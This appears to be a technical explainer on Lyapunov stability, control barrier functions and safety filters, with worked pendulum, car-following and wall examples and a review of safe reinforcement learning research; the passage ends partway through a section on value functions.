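# Lyapunov stability and control barrier functions in safe reinforcement learning and guaranteed safe AI

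## Stability, safe sets and the functions that certify them

Control theory studies how to steer systems that change over time, such as aircraft, power grids and robots. Lyapunov functions and control barrier functions are two of its tools for proving that a system will behave as intended. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of the system a number that falls as the system runs, which proves that the system settles at a target. A control barrier function assigns each state a number that is non-negative inside a safe set and negative outside it. Some available action always keeps that number from falling too fast, so a controller can keep the system inside the set. In both cases, showing that one function satisfies a simple inequality at every state removes the need to examine every possible future.

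Engineers developed these methods for systems whose equations they knew. Researchers have since applied them to reinforcement learning, where a computer learns the controller and often the equations too. Researchers in "guaranteed safe AI" want related proofs about far more general systems. How far the methods extend depends on what their proofs assume, and those assumptions are easiest to see in the classical versions.

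### States, actions and policies

Suppose a pendulum consists of a weight on a rigid rod, with a motor at the pivot. Its *state* is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, here the rod's angle $\theta$ and its rate of change $\dot\theta$. The *action* is what the controller sets, here the motor's torque. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines how the state changes, given the current state and action. For the pendulum, this rule is Newton's law applied to gravity, friction and the motor's torque. A *policy*, or controller, is a rule that chooses an action from the state, such as "push against the direction of motion, and harder when the swing is faster".

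A system with state $x$ and action $u$ has dynamics $\dot x = f(x,u)$ in continuous time, or $x_{t+1} = f(x_t,u_t)$ in discrete time. Once a policy $\pi$ is fixed, the state determines the action, and the continuous-time dynamics become $\dot x = f(x,\pi(x))$. Lyapunov's results are about systems with no free input, so they apply to a system combined with its policy.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy by trial and error. The algorithm tries actions, records a cost or reward for each, and adjusts the policy to lower the total long-run cost. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that most such algorithms explore all possible actions, and that only the final policy is expected to perform well. This exploration is harmless in an Atari game, but a self-driving car that learned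 by steering at random would almost certainly crash before it found a good policy.

### What "stable" means

An equilibrium is a state where the system stays if it starts exactly there. The pendulum has one hanging straight down at rest and another balanced straight up. By convention, the equilibrium of interest is at the origin, $x=0$.

The origin is *Lyapunov stable* if paths that start close to it stay close. Formally, for every distance $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that any path starting within $\delta$ of the origin remains within $\varepsilon$ of it forever. The origin is *asymptotically stable* if, in addition, every path that starts close enough converges to it. A frictionless pendulum given a small push swings forever, so its lower equilibrium is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. Friction makes the lower equilibrium asymptotically stable, but the upright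 equilibrium is unstable with or without friction.

A system can converge to a point without that point being stable. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives an example in the plane, with distance $r$ from the centre and angle $\theta$, that obeys $\dot r = r(1-r)$ and $\dot\theta = \sin^2(\theta/2)$. Every path except the one that stays at the centre converges to the point $r=1$, $\theta=0$. But the angle never decreases, so a path that starts at an angle just above zero has to travel all the way round the centre to get back to that point. Such paths exist however close to the point we start, so the point is not stable.

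The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system stays in the set and converges to the target. Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety for their learning algorithm as staying in this region, because a system that leaves it may never recover.

### Lyapunov's conditions

The equation of motion for a pendulum with friction has no closed-form solution for the angle as a function of time (Tedrake, 2024, *Underactuated Robotics*), so we can't solve it to prove that the pendulum comes to rest. Simulation doesn't prove it either, because each run covers only one of infinitely many starting states.

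Energy gives a way round this. For a weight of mass $m$ on a rod of length $l$, with gravity $g$, friction coefficient $b$ and the motor off, the total energy is

$$E = \tfrac12 m l^2\dot\theta^2 - mgl\cos\theta .$$

Differentiating the pendulum's energy $E$ and substituting the equation of motion, $ml^2\ddot\theta + mgl\sin\theta = -b\dot\theta$, gives $\dot E = -b\dot\theta^2$. This is never positive, and the pendulum loses energy whenever it moves, whatever path it takes.

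Aleksandr Lyapunov, a Russian mathematician, showed in 1892 that the function need not be a physical energy. Suppose $V$ is a smooth function with $V(0)=0$ and $V(x)>0$ everywhere else in some neighbourhood of the origin, and suppose that throughout that neighbourhood

$$\dot V(x) = \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) \le 0,$$

where $f$ now describes the system with its controller attached. Then the origin is Lyapunov stable. If $\dot V(x)<0$ at every state except the origin, it is asymptotically stable.

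By the chain rule, $V$ changes along a path through $x$ at the rate $\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)$, the gradient of $V$ at $x$ dotted with the system's velocity there. We can compute this rate from the formulas for $V$ and $f$ without solving for the paths. Because the expression depends only on the state and not on time, a claim about all paths over all future time reduces to a condition that can be checked at each state.

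To prove stability, let $m$ be the lowest value that $V$ takes on the surface of a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the origin. Since $V$ is positive away from the origin, $m>0$, and since $V$ is continuous and zero at the origin, there is a smaller ball in which $V<m$. Along any path that starts in the smaller ball, $V$ starts below $m$ and never rises, so the path can't reach the surface, where $V$ is at least $m$. To prove convergence, suppose $V$ strictly falls but levels off at some $c>0$. Then the path stays at least some fixed distance from the origin, in a region where $V$ falls at no less than some fixed positive rate, so $V$ would eventually go below zero. Since $V$ is never negative, $c=0$.

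The pendulum doesn't quite meet the strict condition, because $\dot E=0$ at the top of each swing, where the rod is momentarily still. A 1961 theorem of Joseph LaSalle covers the gap: under mild conditions, the system converges to the largest set in which it can remain forever with $\dot V=0$. At the top of a swing gravity gets the rod moving again at once, so only the equilibria qualify. (For a claim about every starting state in an unbounded space, $V$ must also grow without limit far from the origin. Otherwise a path could drift off to infinity while $V$ kept falling.)

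In discrete time, the difference $V(\text{next state}) - V(\text{present state})$ replaces the derivative. This form suits reinforcement learning, where the policy acts in steps. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' version, if $V(f(x,\pi(x))) < V(x)$ for every state other than the origin with $V(x)\le c$, then the set of states with $V(x)\le c$ is a region of attraction. Checking this condition requires only one step of the dynamics from each state. The theorem also requires the dynamics to be Lipschitz, meaning that the change in the next state is at most a constant multiple of the change in the present one.

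### A worked example

Tedrake's notes contain an example with a single number as its state:

$$\dot x = -x + x^3 .$$

Near zero the $-x$ term wins and pulls the state back; far away $x^3$ wins and pushes it out. Take $V(x) = x^2/2$. Then

$$\dot V = x\,\dot x = -x^2 + x^4 = -x^2(1-x^2),$$

which is negative for every $x$ strictly between $-1$ and $1$ except zero itself. So every start in that range converges to 0. At $x=0.5$, for instance, $\dot x=-0.375$ and the state heads inwards.

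If the system starts at 1.1 instead, $\dot x = -1.1+1.331 = 0.231$, so $x$ grows at an increasing rate. The equation can be solved by hand, and the solution from 1.1 reaches infinity at a time of about 0.88. The region of attraction is therefore the open interval from $-1$ to $1$. This $V$ certifies all of it in this example, but in general a Lyapunov function may certify only part of the region of attraction. If the check fails at a state, the system may or may not converge from there.

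The certificate also depends on the accuracy of the equation. Suppose the cubic term has an uncertain coefficient, $\dot x=-x+\alpha x^3$ with $\alpha$ anywhere between 3/4 and 3/2. The same $V$ is guaranteed to decrease for every such $\alpha$ only where $|x|<\sqrt{2/3}\approx 0.82$, so the uncertainty shrinks the certified interval by nearly a fifth. Any learned model has this sort of uncertainty, usually with less simple bounds.

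### Staying inside a set

Convergence is often unnecessary and sometimes insufficient. A set is *forward invariant* if the system never leaves it once inside. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this property with stability through a distinction that computer scientists have used since Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness. Stability means that something good eventually happens, in this case that the system reaches its target, while invariance means that something bad never happens.

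Stability and safety do not imply each other. A pendulum with friction always comes to rest, but it can still hit a vase on its first swing. A frictionless pendulum never comes to rest, but its energy is constant, so it will never touch the vase if it starts with too little energy to reach it.

The basic test for invariance dates from 1942, when the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published it in German. (An English version arrived only with Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*; both translators work for Boeing companies.) Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020), in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, put the result informally: a closed set is invariant if and only if, at each point of its boundary, the direction of motion points into the set or runs along its edge. If the set consists of the states where some smooth function $h$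 is non-negative, this becomes

$$\dot h(x) = \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x) \ge 0 \quad\text{wherever } h(x)=0 .$$

What the system does in the interior doesn't matter, since it has to cross the edge to get out.

This form of the test requires that each starting state have only one possible path and that the gradient $\nabla h$ not vanish on the boundary. Without the second condition, the test can give the wrong answer. For example, suppose the safe set is $x\le 0$, described by $h(x)=-x^3$, and the state moves steadily to the right, with $\dot x=1$. At the boundary $\dot h=-3x^2=0$, so the inequality holds even though the state leaves the set. With $h(x)=-x$ for the same set, $\dot h=-1$, so the inequality correctly fails.

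Mathematicians rediscovered Nagumo's condition several times, and engineers arrived at a very similar condition in the 2000s through software verification. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) gives a way to prove that a system starting anywhere in an initial set never enters an unsafe set. A *barrier certificate* is a function $B$ that is positive on the unsafe set, is at most zero on the initial set, and does not increase along paths. Every path from the initial set starts with $B\le 0$, and $B$ cannot rise above zero, so the path never reaches the unsafe set. As with Lyapunov's method, the proof doesn't require computing the path.

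They gave two versions of the last condition. The first requires $\dot B\le 0$ only where $B=0$. This is Nagumo's test with the sign flipped, and it needs the same assumption about the gradient. The second requires $\dot B\le 0$ at every state. It is more restrictive, so it fails to certify some safe systems, but the functions that satisfy it form a convex set, which convex optimisation can search efficiently. Both versions allow for unknown disturbances, provided the inequality holds for every disturbance in a stated range. A later paper, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, added a version for random systems, in which the certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set.

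### Why a Lyapunov function is too strict for safety

For any Lyapunov function $V$ and level $c$, the set of states where $V\le c$ is forward invariant, because $V$ never rises along a path that starts there. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) observe in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* that every Lyapunov function therefore yields a family of barrier functions. If one of these invariant sets contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe.

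A controller that keeps the system safe by making $V$ fall also makes every smaller sublevel set $\{x : V(x) \le c\}$ invariant. Ames and colleagues object that this is far more than safety requires. For example, let $V$ be the squared distance of a car from the centre of its lane. The car is safe as long as it doesn't cross the lane markings. But if $V$ may never rise, the car can't drift even a centimetre further from the centre when it has a metre to spare on either side.

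Tedrake gives a numerical example of this. He adds a constant push to the earlier system, so that $\dot x=-x+x^3+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is known only to lie between $-1/4$ and $1/4$. The set $V\le 1/3$, or roughly $|x|\le 0.82$, is still invariant for every such push, because the inward pull at its edge is stronger than the push. The smaller set $V<1/32$, or $|x|<0.25$, is not invariant, because a push close to $1/4$ carries the state out of it. Requiring $V to fall everywhere would therefore rule out this system, although a state that starts in the larger set never leaves it. Control barrier functions relax the requirement in the interior of the set and tighten it towards the edge.

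### Finding the function

All of this assumes that $V$ is known. A standard calculation finds it for linear systems, and energy is a good first guess for mechanical systems, but nonlinear systems have no general method. Mathematicians proved in the twentieth century that a Lyapunov function must exist for large classes of stable systems, but Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, stress that these theorems do not show how to find it. Checking a candidate is also hard, because the inequality has to hold at each of infinitely many states.

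The best-established automatic method for finding Lyapunov functions works for small polynomial systems. It looks for a polynomial $V$ such that both $V$ and $-\dot V$ are sums of squares, and therefore never negative. The computation required grows steeply with the number of variables, and some polynomial systems that converge from every starting state have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

Machine learning has recently improved guesses at Lyapunov functions. Alfarano and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on examples made by choosing $V$ first and then constructing dynamics along which it decreases. The network found a Lyapunov function for 10.1% of randomly generated polynomial systems, compared with 2.1% for the best existing methods. In *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026), a small language model proposes which terms $V$ should contain, such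 as $x_1^2$ or $x_2^2e^{x_1}$, and a convex optimisation sets their coefficients. Within five minutes per system, this method produced acceptable functions for 54% of 600 synthetic systems and for 92 of 109 examples from the control literature. A standard sum-of-squares program succeeded on 68 of those 109.

Those are large gains, but the synthetic systems have two to five equations each. The acceptance test also combines formal checks with numerical screening, so not every accepted function has a complete proof. Other researchers represent $V$ as a neural network, which is harder to verify because it can take almost any shape. Fu and colleagues report that the solvers used to check such networks often run out of time on systems with only four to six state variables.

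## Control barrier functions and safety filters

Nagumo's test applies to a system whose controller is already in place. Engineers often have a controller that works well but nobody has proved safe, and they want to override it only when it is about to take the system out of the safe set. They need a condition on the action to do this.

### The condition

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set out the definition now in general use. It covers systems of the form

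$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u .$$

Here $f$ gives the motion when the action $u$ is zero, and $g$ gives the effect of each part of the action. Many vehicles and robots fit this form, because forces enter Newton's law linearly. Let the safe set consist of the states where a smooth function $h$ is non-negative. Then $h$ is a *control barrier function* if, at every state in some region containing the safe set, at least one allowed action gives

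$$\dot h = \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x) + \nabla h(x)\,g(x)\,u \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The function $\alpha$ can be any continuous, strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The usual choice is $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$ for some positive constant $\gamma$.

The function $\alpha$ sets how quickly the system may approach the edge of the set. At the edge, $\alpha(h)$ is zero and the condition becomes Nagumo's. If $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, then inside the set $h$ can fall at a rate of at most $\gamma h$, so it stays at or above $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$ and never reaches zero. A large $\gamma$ lets the system approach the edge quickly and turn late, while a small one makes it slow down early. Outside the set, $h$ is negative, so the right-hand side of the condition is positive and $h$ must rise.

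*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) gives an example in which an object moves along a line and the controller sets its velocity $u$ directly. There is a wall at 1 m, so the object's position $x$ should stay at or beyond 3 m. With $h=x-3$ and $\gamma=3$ per second, the condition is $u\ge-3(x-3)$. The object may approach the wall at up to 6 m/s when it is at 5 m, and at up to 0.3 m/s when it is at 3.1 m. If it starts at 2 m, already too close, it has to back away at 3 m/s or more. An earlier definition of control barrier functions, from 2007, required an action with $\dot h\ge0$. Enforcing that at every state is as strict as a Lyapunov condition and forbids any approach to the wall.

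### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem is that any Lipschitz controller whose action satisfies the inequality at every state keeps the system in the safe set, provided the gradient of $h$ doesn't vanish on the boundary. The Lipschitz assumption rules out jumps in the action and ensures that each starting state has exactly one path. The guarantee lasts as long as that path exists, so a separate argument has to show that the state doesn't diverge to infinity in finite time.

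The 2016 paper left out the condition on the gradient, and Ames and colleagues added it in their 2019 survey. The condition matters in the earlier example with $h=-x^3$ and $\dot x=1$, where $\alpha(r)=3r^{2/3}$ satisfies the inequality at every state in the safe set, but the state still leaves the set.

Conversely, if the safe set is compact (closed and bounded), the gradient of $h$ doesn't vanish on the set's boundary, and some Lipschitz controller keeps the system inside, then $h$ is a control barrier function on that set for some $\alpha$. To see why, consider the fastest rate at which $h$ falls under that controller, among safe states where $h$ is at most $r$. This rate is finite because the set is compact, and it is zero or less at $r=0$ by Nagumo's theorem, so some increasing $\alpha$ bounds it.

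The converse can fail when the set is not compact. The 2016 paper's counterexample is $\dot x_1=-\tfrac12x_2$, $\dot x_2=1-x_1^3$ with $h=x_2-x_1^2$, which gives $\dot h = x_1h+1$. The set is invariant because $\dot h=1$ on its boundary. But at any fixed $h>0$, $\dot h\to-\infty$ as $x_1\to-\infty$, so no $-\alpha(h)$ can bound it from below. The converse also doesn't cover states outside the set, so it doesn't guarantee that a system pushed out of the set will return.

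### The smallest correction

Suppose an existing controller proposes the action $k(x)$. A *safety filter* replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the condition:

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\|u-k(x)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h\cdot f+\nabla h\,g\,u\ge-\alpha(h).$$

This is a quadratic program, meaning that the cost is quadratic and the constraint linear in $u$. Computers solve small ones in well under a millisecond, and with a single constraint and no limits on the action we can solve it by hand. Write $b=\nabla h\,g$ and let $s=\nabla h\cdot f+b\,k(x)+\alpha(h)$ be the margin by which the proposed action passes. If $s\ge0$, the filter leaves the action alone. If $s<0$, the permitted actions lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the shortest way there is perpendicular to it, along $b^\top$. Going just far enough to make the margin zero gives

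$$u = k(x)-\frac{s}{\|b\|^2}\,b^\top .$$

If $b=0$ the action has no effect on $\dot h$, but then the definition of a control barrier function already guarantees that $s\ge0$.

In the wall example, suppose the original controller steers toward a target at 0 m, behind the wall, with velocity $-0.5x$. The filtered velocity is the larger of $-0.5x$ and $-3(x-3)$. An object starting at 10 m therefore follows the original controller until it reaches 3.6 m, after which the filter slows it to $-3(x-3)$.

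The same program can also pursue a goal. A *control Lyapunov function* is a Lyapunov function for a system whose action is still open: at every state some action gives $\dot V\le-c(V)$, with $c$ increasing and $c(0)=0$. Reaching the target and staying safe can conflict, so the program adds a slack variable $\delta$ to the Lyapunov condition only:

$$\min_{u,\delta}\ \tfrac12u^\top Hu+p\,\delta^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot V\le-c(V)+\delta,\qquad \dot h\ge-\alpha(h).$$

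The matrix $H$ weights the control effort, and a large $p$ penalizes the slack $\delta$ heavily. When the two conditions conflict, $\delta$ grows and the system stops making progress towards the target, but the safety condition is unchanged. The invariance theorem requires a Lipschitz controller, and Ames and colleagues proved that this controller is Lipschitz under mild assumptions. They could not guarantee this once they added limits on the action.

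The method was tested on adaptive cruise control, with $V=(v-22)^2$ for a driver who has set a speed of 22 m/s. In simulation, the car starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a vehicle moving at 10 m/s. It speeds up to 22 m/s, then drops below that speed as it closes in on the slower vehicle. It brakes harder than the usual comfort limits because the program doesn't include them as constraints.

### Following a car

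A simplified version of this problem shows why braking limits matter. Let $D$ be the gap to the car in front, $v$ our own speed and $v_l$ the lead car's constant speed. The action is our acceleration $a$, so $\dot D=v_l-v$ and $\dot v=a$. The rule of thumb "half the speedometer" asks for a gap in metres of half the speed in km/h, which is the distance covered in $T=1.8$ seconds. So take

$$h=D-Tv,\qquad \dot h=v_l-v-Ta,\qquad \alpha(h)=0.5h .$$

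At $v=25$ m/s (90 km/h) the rule asks for 45 m. Let the lead car be doing 20 m/s.

At $D=50$ m we have $h=5$, and the condition is $-5-1.8a\ge-2.5$, or $a\le-1.39$ m/s². If the cruise control commands a constant speed, the filter brakes at 1.39 m/s² instead. After that, the required braking keeps decreasing as the closing speed falls.

At $D=45$ m we have $h=0$, and the condition is $-5-1.8a\ge0$, or $a\le-2.78$ m/s². A car that can't brake harder than 2 m/s² can't meet this condition, so $h$ isn't a valid control barrier function for that car. Changing $\alpha$ doesn't help, because $\alpha(0)$ is always zero. At the edge of the set, the car can meet the condition only if the closing speed is at most $1.8\times2=3.6$ m/s.

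With full braking from 45 m, the gap falls about half a metre below the required distance and then recovers. If the lead car were travelling at 10 m/s, however, our car would need 56 m to lose the extra 15 m/s and would have only 45 m. The function $h$ would classify that state as safe even though a collision would already be unavoidable.

### Finding a set the brakes can defend

The remedy is to shrink the safe set until the available actions can keep the system inside it. Ames and colleagues describe one method, which starts from a backup manoeuvre such as braking hard or swerving. The new barrier function's value at a state is the lowest value the original safety margin would reach if the system carried out the manoeuvre from there. If that value is non-negative, the manoeuvre is a safe way out.

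For our car the manoeuvre is full braking at $B=2$ m/s². When the closing speed $v-v_l$ exceeds $TB$, the margin bottoms out at

$$h_B=D-Tv-\frac{(v-v_l-TB)^2}{2B},$$

and at lower closing speeds $h_B$ is simply $h$. Behind a car doing 20 m/s, $h_B$ requires a gap of 45.5 m, and behind one doing 10 m/s it requires 77.5 m. Ames and colleagues worked out the corresponding formulas for a lead car that may brake as well. In their simulations the car then kept within a limit of a quarter of gravity, by starting to brake earlier.

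Few systems have such a simple formula for $h$. Simulating the manoeuvre can replace the formula, but the filter also needs the gradient of $h$, which takes a lot of computation to find numerically when there are many state variables. For polynomial systems, sum-of-squares programs can search for $h$ directly. The conditions multiply unknown polynomials together, which makes the problem nonconvex, so the usual procedure alternates between fixing one factor and solving for the other. This procedure can return a smaller safe set than braking could maintain.

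Another option is to compute the safe set on a grid. Ames and colleagues' survey describes doing this for a rebuilt Segway that had to stay within 15 degrees of upright with at most 15 volts to its motors. The engineers used 75 grid points for each of three state variables, over 400,000 in all, and then fitted a polynomial to the resulting set. The filter took 0.4 ms per step on a small onboard computer. When someone kicked the robot, it stayed up with the filter and fell over without it. This is good evidence that the filter works on hardware, though the polynomial only approximates the computed set. Each additional state variable would multiply the number of grid points by 75.

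### When the action works with a delay

If the controller in the wall example sets the object's acceleration instead of its velocity, the filter no longer works with $h=x-3$. The derivative $\dot h=\dot x$ doesn't contain the action, so changing the action has no immediate effect on $\dot h$. Most position limits on machines have this problem because motors produce forces, which determine acceleration.

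An *exponential control barrier function* builds a second function from the first, $h_2=\dot h+\gamma_1h$, and applies the condition to that: $\dot h_2\ge-\gamma_2h_2$. Written out,

$$\ddot h+(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)\dot h+\gamma_1\gamma_2h\ge0 ,$$

and the acceleration appears in $\ddot h$. As long as $h_2\ge0$, we have $\dot h\ge-\gamma_1h$, which keeps $h$ non-negative. If the action appears only in the third derivative or later, the same step can be repeated.

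Moon and colleagues stress that the invariant set now contains only the states where *both* $h$ and $h_2$ are non-negative. In effect, the safe distance depends on the speed. Their example uses $\gamma_1=4.5$ and $\gamma_2=0.5$. With these values, an object at 3.1 m moving towards the wall at 1 m/s satisfies $h\ge0$, but has $h_2=-0.55$. The filter brakes the object, but it still overshoots the 3 m mark by about 9 cm before coming back.

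The construction also assumes unlimited acceleration. For lane keeping, Ames and colleagues dealt with both problems by subtracting a stopping distance from the distance left to the edge of the permitted strip. Their function is $h=m-w^2/(2A)$, where $m$ is the distance to the edge, $w$ is the sideways speed towards it and $A$ is the maximum sideways acceleration. With their limit of 0.3 g, a car drifting towards the edge at 1 m/s must be at least 17 cm from it. They left open the general problem of finding such functions.

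### Checking a whole plan

An ordinary filter uses only the present state, so it can let a car drive into a dead end where the only safe action is to stop. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Non-Control-Affine Systems* (Safari and Hoagg, 2026) extends the method by defining the barrier on the path the system would follow over the next few seconds under its current plan. It uses two functions, the lowest safety margin anywhere along the predicted path and the margin at the path's end with respect to a small set in which a known backup controller can keep the system forever.

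At each step the filter chooses how fast to change the plan and how fast to move along it towards the backup controller. The combined system is linear in these two rates even when the dynamics aren't linear in the steering angle, so the filter can still use a quadratic program. The program always has a solution, because the filter is always allowed to continue with the present plan and end in the backup.

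In 100 simulated drives through a field of 46 obstacles, with limits on acceleration and steering, the car never broke a constraint and reached its goal in 96 runs. The method took about 1 to 2 ms per step. A conventional method that re-optimises the whole path at every step reached the goal in 92 runs and took 19 to 57 ms per step. The proof assumes that the predicted path is correct, which it was in these simulations.

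### Errors in the model and the measurements

Real models have some error. Suppose the true $\dot h$ can be lower than the model's by up to $d$. With $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$, the filter then guarantees only $\dot h\ge-\gamma h-d$, so $h$ can fall to $-d/\gamma$ but no lower. If our car's computer estimates the lead car's speed at 20 m/s when it is 19, then $d=1$, and with $\gamma=0.5$ the gap can end up 2 m short. With a bounded error, the system is still guaranteed to stay in a set, but a larger one, as long as the filter's condition also holds a little way outside the safe set and the brakes are strong enough to meet it.

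If the radar always reads the gap 2 m too long, the filter enforces the wrong safe set, and the true gap can again end up 2 m short. Raising $\gamma$ reduces the earlier shortfall but not this one, because this one comes from an error in the measured state.

An engineer who knows a bound on the error can build it into the condition. Allowing for $d=1$ at $D=50$ m raises the required braking from 1.39 to 1.94 m/s², nearly all that our car has. A larger error bound requires even more braking, which can leave the program with no solution. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (Panja, 2024) describes adaptive versions that estimate unknown constants in the model while the system runs. Panja also points out that a digital controller holds each action until its next update, so the state can leave the safe set between updates if the interval is too long.

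Some disturbances, such as another driver cutting in just ahead, exceed any reasonable bound. Moon and colleagues place a second, failsafe boundary beyond the first, for example at the wall itself when the first is at the 3 m mark. Their constraint pushes back harder as the system nears the failsafe boundary, so the system can cross the first boundary without crossing the second.

### Filters around learning policies

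The filter does not depend on how the existing controller chooses its actions, so that controller can be a neural network that is still being trained. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) put a filter around two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. They started from a rough model and used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives error bars with its estimates, to learn what the model left out. The filter assumed the worst case within those error bars. When no action could satisfy the condition, a very heavily penalised slack variable allowed the filter to choose the action that violated it least.

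With a plain filter, the learning algorithm keeps updating the actions it proposed rather than those the system carried out. Cheng and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the filter's past corrections and added its output to the policy's proposals, so that learning continued from the safe behaviour.

Their first task was to balance a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, using a model with the mass and length both 40% too high. In the second, the policy drove the fourth of five cars in a line and tried to save fuel while keeping a hard minimum gap of 2 m. Neither filtered algorithm left the safe set during training. Without the filter, both swung the pendulum far outside its range, and almost all the driving trials had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never learned to drive well, with or without the filter, but the filter still kept the car safe. The method's main attraction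 is that safety does not depend on how well the policy learns.

The experiments were simulations with few state variables, and the guarantee holds only with the probability that the error bars are right. Cheng and colleagues also make what they call a "significant assumption" that a safe set is given and that the available actions can keep the system inside it. They note that computing such a set is hard.

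Researchers have since moved to walking robots, and most have given up part of the safety proof to do so. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) filtered a humanoid's actions only during simulated training and rewarded the policy for proposing actions that needed no correction. The real robot, a Unitree G1, then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. The paper's theorem bounds the error from applying a continuous-time filter in discrete steps, and the bound tightens as the steps shrink. But the theorem applies to a simplified model in which the controller sets velocities directly and the filter is in place. The real robot has no filter checking its actions, so the case for its safety rests on the tests.

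A safety filter that only avoids failure can prevent a robot from doing its job. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot with 36 state variables had to cross a 25 cm gap under a policy trained only to walk. With a filter that only avoided failure, the robot rarely made the jump in simulation. The paper's filter also required that the robot could still reach the far side and remain safe there. It turned the walking policy's actions into a successful jump, both in simulation and on the real robot.

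*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2026) also learns the filter. One network estimates the worst harm that would follow from an action if the robot acted as safely as possible afterwards. Another changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping that estimate within bounds. Neither network needs a model of the dynamics. On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, walking near a protected region, the method achieved a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the unfiltered policy's reward.

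If someone pushes the robot hard enough, no safe action exists and an ordinary quadratic program has no solution. The learned filter instead picks the action with the least predicted harm. After a strong push in simulation, the robot stopped trying to balance and fell away from a group of boxes representing a person. Zhang and colleagues also ran the same policies on a real G1, though only as a demonstration. They state that their learned condition is an estimate, not a formal certificate, because neither network's output comes with an error bound.

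## Reinforcement learning with Lyapunov certificates, and the cost of checking them

Cheng and colleagues' filter kept a learning policy inside a safe set that the user had to supply. Berkenkamp and colleagues start with only a rough model and a policy that already works close to the target. Their algorithm uses each round of data to certify a larger region of attraction and improve the policy.

### Learning inside the certified region

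The true dynamics $f$ are the sum of a known rough model and an unknown error. A Gaussian process estimates $f$ from noisy measurements. For each state and action it gives a prediction $\mu(x,u)$ of the next state and a standard deviation $\sigma(x,u)$. The method assumes that, for some number $\beta$,

$$\|f(x,u)-\mu(x,u)\|_1\le\beta\,\sigma(x,u)$$

at every state and action, throughout learning, with probability at least $1-\delta$. (The 1-norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the components.)

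An error in the next state leads to an error in the next value of $V$. If $V$ has Lipschitz constant $L_V$, the next value is at most

$$U(x,u)=V(\mu(x,u))+L_V\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u).$$

In each round, the algorithm first adjusts the policy to lower the long-run cost, with a penalty that grows as $U$ rises relative to $V(x)$. It then holds the policy fixed and finds the largest level $c$ such that $U(x,\pi(x))<V(x)$ at every state with $V(x)\le c$ other than the target. If the error bounds hold, $V$ falls at all of these states even in the worst case they allow, so the set where $V(x)\le c$ is a region of attraction.

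The algorithm then picks the state-action pair whose effect on $V$ is most uncertain, choosing among states in the region and actions with $U(x,u)\le c$. It drives the system to that state and tries the action. The measurement narrows the error bars, which can let the next round certify a larger region.

An exploratory action can raise $V$ as long as it keeps the system in the certified region, because the certified policy can bring the system back from there. A policy update that shrinks the certified region does no harm either, because the engineer can return to the previous policy, whose certificate is still valid.

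Berkenkamp and colleagues also analyse an idealised version of their algorithm that always picks the policy with the largest certifiable $c$. After finitely many measurements, it explores at least as much as an algorithm given the next value of $V$ to within a chosen accuracy throughout the safe set. Nobody can solve this policy optimisation in general, so the practical algorithm has only the safety guarantee.

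The safety proof assumes deterministic dynamics, with noise only in the measurements. The dynamics and the policy must be Lipschitz with known constants, $V$ must be given, and the starting policy must stabilise some small set around the target. Justifying the error bars requires sensors that observe the full state and a known upper bound on how irregular the unknown part of the dynamics can be. That bound looks like the hardest assumption to defend, because data alone can't rule out irregularities between measurements. The exploration result also assumes that the system can reach any state in its certified region.

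### The pendulum experiment

The test was to balance a simulated pendulum upright with a motor too weak to bring it back beyond a certain angle. The rough model was linear, with too low a mass and no friction. The best policy for that model therefore pushed too weakly and kept the simulated pendulum upright from only a small set of starting states. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each.

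After 50 data points, the certified region had grown considerably and lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the final policy performed much better than the first.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover this run, because Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed $\beta=2$ to learn from less data instead of using the theoretical value, which gives very wide error bars. With $\beta=2$, the bound is likely to hold at any given state, but not at all states at once. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of a normal distribution, so on a grid of thousands of points a few of the bounds may well be wrong. The best evidence that the certificate was right is the comparison with the true region of attraction, which is available only in simulation.

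### Value functions as Lyapunov functions

The theory takes $V$ as given. In the experiment, $V$ came from reinforcement learning itself, as the *value function*, which is the total future cost of following the policy from a given state. Without discounting, this total is the cost $r$ of the first step plus the total from the next state onwards:

$$V(x)=r(x,\pi(x))+V(f(x,\pi(x))).$$

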